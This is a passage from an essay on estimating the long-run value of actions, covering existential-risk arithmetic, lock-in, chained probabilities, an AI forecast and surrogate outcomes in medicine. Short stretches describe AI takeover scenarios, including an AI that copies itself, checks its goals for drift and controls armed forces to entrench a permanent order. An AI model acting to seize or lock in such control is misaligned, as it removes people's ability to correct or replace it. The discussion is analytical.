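Suppose each century we survive has value v, and each carries an existential risk r of 20 per cent. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)v/r = 0.8v/0.2 = 4v. If we remove all of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later ones, the value rises to v/r = 5v. We have gained only v, the value of one century.

Removing all of this century's risk gains v, whatever the level of r. Halving it gains half a century of life, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. When the risk is higher, there is more to remove, but the future we save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a fixed amount of risk, such as a tenth of a percentage point, gains less when risk is high, with a gain of 0.005v at a 20 per cent risk and 0.5v at 0.2 per cent.

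Thorstad concludes that if the risk of extinction stays high, preventing it is less important, because the future we are protecting is less valuable. People who believe the risk is high usually think this makes prevention more important.

The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one, but mostly when risk is low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

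| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk each century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Even a permanent improvement in safety adds surprisingly little value if the remaining risk is high. In the version without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of v, while cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45v.

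Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to a well-known calculation by Bostrom. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives, so reducing the risk of losing them by one in 100 million seems to save 100 million lives. But this treats survival as something we only have to secure once. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to be no more than about two in a million in each of 10 million centuries. Estimates for this century are often as high as 15 or 20 per cent. A project that makes only this century safer shouldn't be credited with the value of all the others.

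Thorstad finds a similar problem in a 2017 study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In one of their models, this bought a year of life for $18 to $50, cheaper than the roughly $100 that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for good global health work. But people saved from a pandemic can still die in another catastrophe. The cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century.

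### Whether the danger will pass

Those who think preventing extinction is enormously valuable can reply that risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it invents technologies that could destroy it, and becomes fairly safe if it learns to control them. Surviving this century would then bring us closer to a very long future. *High risk, low reward* accepts that this reply could succeed, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

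| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and they can expect a long life afterwards, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

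He then considers three reasons to expect a sharp fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by learning to act as one. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population. Uniting everyone would therefore enlarge the group whose safety their governments care about by at most twentyfold, and the argument needs a much bigger change.

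Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. The danger in his model comes from consumption, whereas most people who expect a catastrophe worry about new technology. Thorstad adds that safety research can create dangers of its own, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push one towards it.

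The third reason is space settlement. If people lived on many planets, humanity could survive an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption on one of them. But Ord puts the total risk from nature at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six from all causes. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach people on Mars. The distances between star systems might protect people from these as well, but only after thousands of years.

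These objections show that nobody has proved risk will fall, but the argument for preventing extinction doesn't need proof. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that risk drops from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent after this century, and that it otherwise stays at 20 per cent. In the simple model, removing this century's risk is worth 2,000v if risk falls and v if it doesn't, or about 21v on average. Thorstad also leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one system in charge of managing every other risk. This is a large omission, because AI is one of the main reasons people think the risk is high now.

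*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum reply to Thorstad, argues that constant risk may be lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If Stern's figure and one of 0.01 per cent for Ng are equally likely to be right, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. A constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same expected lifespan. Removing a fixed amount of risk is more valuable when risk is lower. But in the simple model without growth, the value of removing a fixed share stays the same, so whether risk will fall matters more.

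### Changes that have lasted for centuries

Some changes have lasted far longer than the people who made them. DNA from present-day groups in India suggests that populations there mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, after which most groups married mainly among themselves. Marriage within caste has outlasted many kingdoms and empires. Religions have also kept some teachings and institutions for thousands of years. Tarsney suggests that good values might last in the same way if people could find the right combination of ideas, traditions and institutions to support them.

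These cases refute the claim that every effect disappears within a few generations. They are weaker evidence about the far future, partly because we notice the customs that survived and forget the many that didn't. If a custom has a one in 1,900 chance of ending each year, it will last 1,900 years on average. That yearly chance is still about four times too high for Tarsney's pandemic research to beat the health spending.

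There may also have been many people who could have started a long-lasting custom. If Indian groups would have stopped intermarrying a century later anyway, whoever first got them to stop made a difference only for that century. Few people have predicted their own influence so far ahead. Tarsney suggests some arguable exceptions, such as the founders of family fortunes and dynasties, who may have foreseen some of their effects on distant heirs.

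### How the future could become locked in

Forethought argues that the coming century may differ from the past because civilisation could enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It calls this lock-in and thinks it is at least as likely this century as extinction. An effect that would normally fade would then only have to last until lock-in. Suppose a reform loses 2 per cent of its remaining effect each year. After 50 years, 36 per cent of the effect would be left, and lock-in at that point could preserve it. Without lock-in, 0.004 per cent would be left after 500 years.

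Forethought gives the example of a dictator who seizes power for 10 years and uses that time to find ways of holding it for 20 more. If advanced AI arrives during those 20 years, the dictator might use it to stay in control permanently. In that case, preventing the seizure of power would affect the whole future. Before advanced AI, the same dictatorship would have ended when the dictator died.

The first way this could happen is through AI that enforces a constitution or a set of laws. Human rulers die, and their successors want different things. A digital system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and compare its goals with the original version's to check that they haven't changed. If it also controlled the world's armed forces, people might be unable to remove it.

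Copying a set of rules exactly doesn't guarantee that a government based on them will last. Tarsney observes that a lasting constitution has to be strong enough to resist powerful people with bad aims and flexible enough to deal with new circumstances. AI might solve the first problem and make the second worse. If the system can reinterpret its rules, its behaviour may drift over thousands of years, and if it can't, an event its designers never imagined may break it. The designers would also have to give the system the goals they intended. If they failed, it might still lock in a permanent order that nobody chose.

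The other route to lock-in is the division of space. Forethought thinks a group that holds a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker. Targets many light years away are hard to hit, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first groups to claim the stars might keep them for as long as the stars last, and a small change in the rules for claiming them could affect a large share of the future.

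All this is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. A threat to destroy resources would also do little to stop an attacker who wanted to end what the defenders were doing, not take their resources. Even if borders hold, the people inside them can change their minds, split into factions or trade territory away. To keep its original values, each group would need some way to bind its descendants, such as the AI-enforced laws that Forethought describes. So the division of space can fix who owns what, but it probably can't fix how the owners use it unless the first mechanism works too.

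If lock-in is possible, delaying it may be as useful as trying to choose what gets locked in. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major international laws expire unless countries renew them. These measures could be valuable even if they lasted only a few decades, as long as people used the time to make a better permanent choice.

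## Putting probabilities on the chain

An effect that would last a million years is worth little if it will almost certainly never happen. Once analysts have traced a chain of events and checked that its result would last, they have to estimate how likely each event is to lead to the next.

A path is one complete run of events from the decision to a final outcome. Its probability is the probability of the first event, times the probability of the next event given that the first has happened, and so on:

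P(path) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

One intervention can lead down many paths, so the counterfactual difference is a sum over all of them:

Counterfactual difference = Σ [P(path given the act) − P(path given the baseline)] × V(path)

Σ means "add up over every path", and V(path) is the fraction of achievable value that the path leads to. If the act doesn't change a path's probability, that path adds nothing to the sum. The sum should include harmful paths as well as good ones.

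### A treaty that might backfire

Imagine a foundation that could pay for talks on an arms-control treaty. It estimates that its grant would raise the chance of a treaty by 0.10, or ten percentage points. A treaty would raise the chance of a stable peace by 0.20, and a stable peace would add 0.05 to the fraction of achievable value. (All these numbers are invented.) The path through peace is worth:

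0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = +0.0010

But the treaty would also create a powerful international inspectorate, which might seize control. The foundation thinks this raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.03, and that such a tyranny would cost 0.40 of achievable value:

0.10 × 0.03 × (−0.40) = −0.0012

The total is −0.0002, so the grant does slight harm in expectation, even though it is almost seven times as likely to bring about peace as tyranny.

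This calculation multiplies changes in probability, while the path formula multiplies the probabilities themselves, but both give the same result here. Suppose the grant raises the chance of a treaty from 30 to 40 per cent, and a treaty raises the chance of peace from 30 to 50 per cent. The overall chance of peace is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 36 per cent without the grant and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38 per cent with it. The difference is 0.02, which equals the product of the two changes, 0.10 × 0.20.

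The shortcut works only if each link acts solely through the next one. If the talks build trust between the governments even without an agreement, the grant also has a route to peace that bypasses the treaty. If that route raised the chance of peace by 0.01, it would add 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and make the total positive, at +0.0003.

The 0.20 also has to be an estimate for the particular treaty this grant would bring about. Governments that already get on well are more likely to sign treaties, so comparing countries with and without treaties would exaggerate a treaty's effect on peace. And if the grant secures a treaty only by weakening its terms, that treaty will do less than a typical one. Adding the two paths together also assumes that peace is worth as much under a tyranny as without one.

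### Which estimate decides the sign

The foundation can vary one input at a time and hold the others fixed.

| Input | Estimate | Total if halved | Total if doubled | Total is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant's effect on the chance of a treaty | 0.10 | −0.0001 | −0.0004 | 0 |
| Treaty's effect on the chance of peace | 0.20 | −0.0007 | +0.0008 | 0.24 |
| Value of peace | 0.05 | −0.0007 | +0.0008 | 0.06 |
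| Treaty's effect on the chance of tyranny | 0.03 | +0.0004 | −0.0014 | 0.025 |
| Cost of tyranny | 0.40 | +0.0004 | −0.0014 | 0.33 |

The grant's effect on the chance of a treaty changes the size of the total but can't change its sign, because both paths run through the treaty. Studying that effect therefore wouldn't help the foundation work out whether the grant does good or harm.

Any of the other four inputs could reverse the verdict, but the chance of tyranny needs the smallest change, half a percentage point. It is also probably the hardest to estimate. Historians can compare what happened after many treaties, but nobody has ever observed a permanent tyranny. If the true figure could be anything from 0.01 to 0.05, the total could be anything from +0.0006 to −0.0010. (Some philosophers would report that range and refuse to pick a number inside it.)

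The foundation can use this to decide what to investigate next. Suppose 0.01 and 0.05 are equally likely, and a study could show which is right. Without the study, the foundation should refuse the grant, which yields 0. With the study, it makes the grant only if the answer is 0.01, gaining 0.0006 half the time, or 0.0003 on average. The foundation could also try to change the treaty. If an expiry clause, of the kind Forethought recommends for major international laws, halved the risk of tyranny without weakening the peace, the grant would be worth +0.0004.

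### Overestimating and underestimating a chain

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although they were judging a narrower event.

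Anyone who writes out a chain of consequences risks overestimating its probability, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If each of five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look far too unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* names this error and gives the example of Donald Trump's first campaign for president. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or 1.6 per cent overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

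Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the start. The mistake was to keep the later probabilities at 50 per cent. If Trump had passed four stages, Silver had probably misjudged Republican voters, and the remaining stages would be easier than he had thought. People find it hard to imagine in advance how much a run of surprises should change their minds.

People are also reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 1. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* observes that the market price implied about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of surviving the convention. Without the market, these figures might have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know the research on overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. But a forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent can make almost anything look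 unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent give a combined probability of 11 per cent, and twenty give 1 per cent.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. An analyst who corrects for this by adding up the chances of each route can overestimate the total. Twenty routes with a 5 per cent chance each add up to 100 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 64 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as 5 per cent if they all depend on the same condition.

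Ignoring such connections can do serious harm. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of the Clark family in England, who lost two babies. A paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. But cot deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings. If one death made another ten times as likely, the chance of two would be about 1 in 7 million.

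### A 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AI

In 2023 two forecasters, one of them an engineer at OpenAI, tried to avoid these mistakes in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They divided this into ten steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
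|---|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Getting running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Building cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Greatly expanding production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoiding derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoiding delays caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
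| Avoiding derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoiding derailment by a pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoiding derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The pair knew that almost any list of ten steps will produce a low probability, but they argued that their steps were general enough to cover every plausible route. They also said they had adjusted the probabilities of later steps to assume that the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they thought the world would build chip factories much faster if AI was going well.

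Critics thought the forecasters hadn't adjusted their estimate of the risk of war enough. Much of that risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had already expanded chip production enormously. One of the forecasters called this a great criticism and agreed that their figure might be too high.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to multiplying the steps. Better algorithms can make up for weaker chips, and highly capable AI can manage with worse robots, so progress in one area may compensate for failure in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that five random quantities have an above-average sum by requiring each one to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, that gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2. He also thought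 that AI able to do research would speed up everything else on the list. He later conceded that the pair's estimate of running costs had allowed for algorithms much better than the brain.

Another critic noted that the list had five ways for progress to go off track and none for it to get back on. An international race to build AI, a boom in investment, or help from an early, expensive AI might speed progress up. If each of three such events had a 5 per cent chance of putting the world back on track, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to over 14 per cent. Even at 1 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. The forecasters accepted that including such events was reasonable and would greatly raise the estimate.

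Later evidence has favoured the critics. One of the forecasters had told Christiano that they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI is responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason for moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

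Forecasters in general have made the same kind of error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people, himself included, had expected less. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many sceptics remain.

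An AI that outperforms every human researcher wouldn't meet the 2023 definition by itself, because the definition covers nearly all human work, including plumbing and nursing. But if one arrives in 2027, it will have 16 years to help design the robots and cut the costs before the 2043 deadline. The pair had assumed that any success would come close to the deadline, so a war or pandemic had a good chance of delaying it too long.

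The estimate of 0.4 per cent now looks far too low, and better numbers for a few steps wouldn't have fixed it. Even someone certain of the algorithms, the fast learning and the low running costs would get only 10 per cent from multiplying the probabilities of the other seven steps.

### The worlds an act saves

The last number on a path also has to be conditional on everything before it. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, applies this to preventing extinction. The world a project saves may be quite different from the average world, because it is one in which the disaster the project prevents was about to happen.

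In his example, nobody knows whether humans can become permanently peaceful or whether violence will always return. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a war that kills everyone is more likely if humans are incurably violent, so preventing such a war disproportionately saves violent worlds. If those worlds would be full of torture and further wars, extinction would prevent that suffering.

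To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that humans can become peaceful, which would make the future worth 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that they can't, which would make it worth −0.2. The average future is worth +0.10, and so is a future saved from an asteroid. Now suppose the chance of extinction through war is 1 per cent in the peaceful case and 9 per cent in the violent one. If a war is about to kill everyone, the chance that humans are incurably violent is:

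(0.4 × 0.09) / (0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 86 per cent

The future saved from the war is then worth 0.14 × 0.3 − 0.86 × 0.2, or about −0.13, so preventing the war would do harm in expectation. The earlier calculation about well-run and badly run worlds showed that this effect can make survival less valuable. Here it makes the value of survival negative when the threat is war, but not when it is another cause of extinction.

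Readers of the essay objected that many nuclear wars might start by accident, and that an accident reveals little about human nature. If accidents added six percentage points to the risk in both kinds of world, the saved future would be worth slightly more than zero. Readers also argued that even a deliberate war might reveal more about one leader or one crisis than about how people will behave in a million years. One reader expected the long-run value of the future to depend mostly on general facts that hold whichever disaster we avoid, such as that people tend to seek what makes them happy. Trammell thought this plausible but said somebody should check.

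These doubts make it hard to justify not preventing a nuclear war on such grounds. The argument seems more useful for choosing between projects. A campaign to make people care about more of their fellow creatures would reduce the risk of war only if it changed them, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones. One reader applied the idea to AI alignment, where research makes the difference only if the problem is neither so easy that anyone would solve it nor so hard that nobody can. In that case, some developers would build dangerous AI without the research, so spreading caution among them would also help.

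### One long chain or many separate reasons

Some people avoid relying on a single calculation because one bad estimate can reverse the answer. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of deciding. A "sequence" thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each number in it and accepts the result. A "cluster" thinker looks at the choice from several angles, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and gives each a limited weight based on how likely its conclusion is to survive further investigation.

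Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space settlement more likely. A sequence thinker might halve the vaccine estimate twice, for exaggerated evidence and possible incompetence. They might cut the space estimate by 95 per cent for speculation, 75 per cent for possible incompetence, 80 per cent because experts prefer the vaccines and another 95 per cent because such charities have a worse record. That leaves one 8,000th of the original space estimate, but the space charity would still come out ahead if that estimate had been more than 2,000 times the vaccine one. A cluster thinker would count the high estimate as one point in the space charity's favour and choose the vaccines, which do better from every angle that seems reliable.

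Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions. A long calculation can go badly wrong because of one poor estimate or one missing condition. In most forecasting systems, if one model differs from the others by a factor of 10 billion, the likely explanation is a programming error. He imagines a drunk person who has calculated that jumping from a height has a high expected value. That person can't fix the problem by adjusting the numbers, because they would choose the adjustments with the same impaired judgment. He also thinks people who rely on a single calculation are too willing to accept an obvious harm now for a speculative benefit later.

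Simple mathematics supports his caution. Suppose we estimate from experience that a charity does about 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and from an argument that it does 10, give or take 10. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is about 1.09. If the argument's estimate were instead 1,000, give or take 1,000, the combined estimate would be only about 1.001, because the larger estimate is so much less certain. This result depends on assuming a bell curve, though. If a few charities really are thousands of times better than the rest, extreme claims deserve more weight.

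*Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects* illustrates a compromise with made-up numbers for the Against Malaria Foundation. Bed nets do 1 unit of good in the short term and 10 in the medium term. In the long term they do 100 units of good if economic growth turns out well and 100 units of harm if it doesn't. With a 60 per cent chance that growth is good, the expected long-term effect is +20, and the total before any adjustment is 31. The essay then divides the medium-term effect by 10 and the long-term effect by 20 because they are less certain, which reduces the total to 3.

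Someone who maximises expected value will object that the 60 per cent already allows for the uncertainty, so the division counts it twice. The division can change the decision. If the chance that growth is good were 40 per cent, the plain total would be −9 and the weighted total +1.

Cluster thinking also has drawbacks, and Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking. An explicit chain of reasoning lets other people find its weak steps, and it can reveal an important idea that experts have missed. He at first resisted the arguments for giving to poorer countries and for worrying about global catastrophes because they looked like naive chains of logic, but he later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. GiveWell therefore traces causes in detail when it investigates a charity, but gives the resulting estimate limited weight when it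 chooses.

This seems like good advice for the treaty. A total of −0.0002 that depends on half a percentage point is too fragile to decide on alone, so the foundation should also ask how similar treaties have worked out and what people who negotiate them think. The chain was still useful because it drew attention to the inspectorate.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Even someone who trusts every number may hesitate to act on the result if it depends on a very small chance of something enormous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000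 of them the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a "reckless" theory, every swap in the series is worth making, and so is trading any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a "timid" theory, some swap in the series is not worth making, so it is right to pass up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories violate transitivity, one of the four conditions behind the gamble scale.

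Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, because it then ranks even the smallest chance of an infinite reward above any guaranteed finite one. Without a limit, some expected values can also be undefined. Someone who gives even a little credence to a reckless theory, and averages across theories by expected value, will tend to act recklessly too.

On a scale with a top value of 1, a chance of one in 10^21 can never be worth more than 10^−21, which makes the theory timid. Someone already close to the top would refuse to accept a 0.1 per cent loss in probability for any improvement, however large. Beckstead and Thomas add that on timid views, the right choice can depend on remote events that we can't affect. If the limit applies to the whole universe, for example, whether to take a gamble today might depend on how many happy people lived in a distant galaxy long ago.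 Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principle behind this objection is inconsistent with recklessness too, so one can't use the principle to defend recklessness without restricting it.

Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold. Petra Kosonen argues that the case for caring about the far future can survive this, according to a summary of her *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. The harder problem is deciding which probabilities to compare with the threshold. The grant raises the chance of peace by 2 percentage points and the chance of tyranny by 0.3. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the foundation would ignore the tyranny and make the grant. But if it listed three kinds of peace separately, each with a chance of about 0.7 per cent, it would have to ignore those too, and the grant would appear to do nothing. A threshold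 of one in a billion would keep both paths and still rule out the devil's last ticket. But someone could still exclude the tyranny by dividing it into so many versions that the probability of each fell below the threshold.

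## What goes wrong when the tracing stops too early

An analyst can avoid tiny probabilities and vast values by stopping at an early, measurable result. Medicine has good examples of how this goes wrong, because researchers can often follow patients to the final outcome and check whether the early result predicted it well.

### The heart drug trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress these beats, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, tested whether they did.

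According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned each of these patients a drug or a placebo, without the patients or their doctors knowing which. For two of the drugs, Wiki Journal Club counts 432 patients on encainide, 323 on flecainide and 743 on placebo.

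In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving both drugs because too many of the patients taking them had died. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
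| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about five extra deaths for every hundred patients treated. Everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment, so a failure to suppress the extra heartbeats can't explain the higher death rate. The researchers continued testing a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. The researchers stopped that part of the trial in 1991.

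Doctors call the extra beats a surrogate outcome, an early, measurable result that stands in for the one that matters. In a smaller trial, researchers stopped at a surrogate outcome even though they had also recorded deaths. They gave lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died and one on placebo. Among those still available for heart recordings in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, the researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats, and added that they hadn't designed the study to evaluate survival. But the recordings left out patients who had died, so if the drug had killed those with the worst heartbeats, the remaining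 patients on it would have looked healthier as a group.

People can also read too much into the larger trial. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines later warned against this whole class of drugs for many kinds of heart disease without relevant data. All the trial's patients had previously had heart attacks, and few had undergone procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. The trial shows that fewer extra beats doesn't imply fewer deaths in patients like these, but it can't show whether flecainide is dangerous for someone with a different heart condition.

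### How two good links can make a bad chain

The drugs may have harmed patients in a way unrelated to the extra beats, and the trial couldn't identify the mechanism. But a treatment can also kill people without any side effect, even if it improves a marker on average and improving that marker helps people on average.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, everyone starts with a low level of some marker in their blood. Thirty are healthy at that level, and a rise in the marker would kill them. The other 70 will die unless their marker rises. A new treatment raises the marker only in the first 30.

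| | The 30 | The 70 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Live | Die | 30 |
| Marker raised in everyone | Die | Live | 70 |
| Treatment | Die | Die | 0 |

In a group of 100 patients, the treatment raises the marker in 30 and lowers it in nobody. Raising the marker in all 100 would save 70 and kill 30, a net gain of 40 lives. But the treatment saves nobody and kills 30, because the 30 patients whose marker it raises are the ones a higher marker harms.

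Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that positive signs for both average effects don't rule it out, and neither does a strong correlation between the marker and the outcome.

The same thing can happen in a chain of social consequences. A scholarship might raise the number of graduates, and a degree might raise most people's earnings, but the scholarship could still lower earnings overall if it mainly attracts students who would have earned more as apprentices. To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to estimate each link's effect on the people or events that the previous link changed.

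*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- Among treated patients, those with a higher marker do at least as well as those with a lower one, and the same is true among untreated patients.
- Whatever level we choose as "high", treatment makes a high marker at least as likely.
- At any given level of the marker, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

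To see why these are enough, let s stand for the level of the marker and split each group's survival rate by level:

P(live if treated) = Σ P(live given s, treated) × P(s if treated)

≥ Σ P(live given s, untreated) × P(s if treated)

≥ Σ P(live given s, untreated) × P(s if untreated) = P(live if untreated)

The step from the first line to the second uses the condition about patients with the same marker level. The step to the last line uses the other two conditions, that treatment shifts people towards higher marker levels and that people at higher levels do at least as well as people at lower ones.

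In the example, untreated patients with a low marker have a 30 per cent chance of living, while treated patients with a low marker have none. A trial that measured only the marker could not reveal this difference, because finding it requires data on who lived.

Even a marker that never misleads in this way can miss harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases where a treatment makes nobody's marker worse, and improving the marker harms nobody, but the treatment still harms some people directly.

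### Predicting late results from early ones

People often have to make a decision before they can see its final outcome. A school authority, for example, can't put off a decision on class sizes for 40 years to see whether smaller classes raise pupils' lifetime earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose combining many early results into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

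The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that measured only early results, and the other follows different people for long enough to record the late result as well. Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In a separate survey, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. (These figures are invented.) The predicted effect of smaller classes is then:

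4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

The prediction is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that chance, or some characteristic the researchers recorded, decides who gets the small classes. Surrogacy means that once we know pupils' scores and backgrounds, knowing their class size doesn't help us predict whether they will finish school. Comparability means that pupils with the same scores and backgrounds are equally likely to finish school in both sets of data.

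Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Small classes may also improve skills that tests don't measure, so the scores would miss part of the effect. Or an unrecorded factor, such as help from parents, may raise both scores and the chance of finishing school. The 100-patient example violates surrogacy in this second way. The treatment works only through the marker, but an unrecorded difference between patients determines both whose marker rises and who lives. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company with this problem could get customers to use its product more at first but lose more of them in the end. The two data sets alone can't reveal the problem, because neither contains both the treatment and the late result.

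Researchers can test the method by hiding long-run results they already have. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training experiment in California. They hid the later results from Riverside, hid who had received training at three other sites, and tried to recover the effect in Riverside. With a year and a half of data, their estimate came close to the effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index leaves out random changes in people's later lives.

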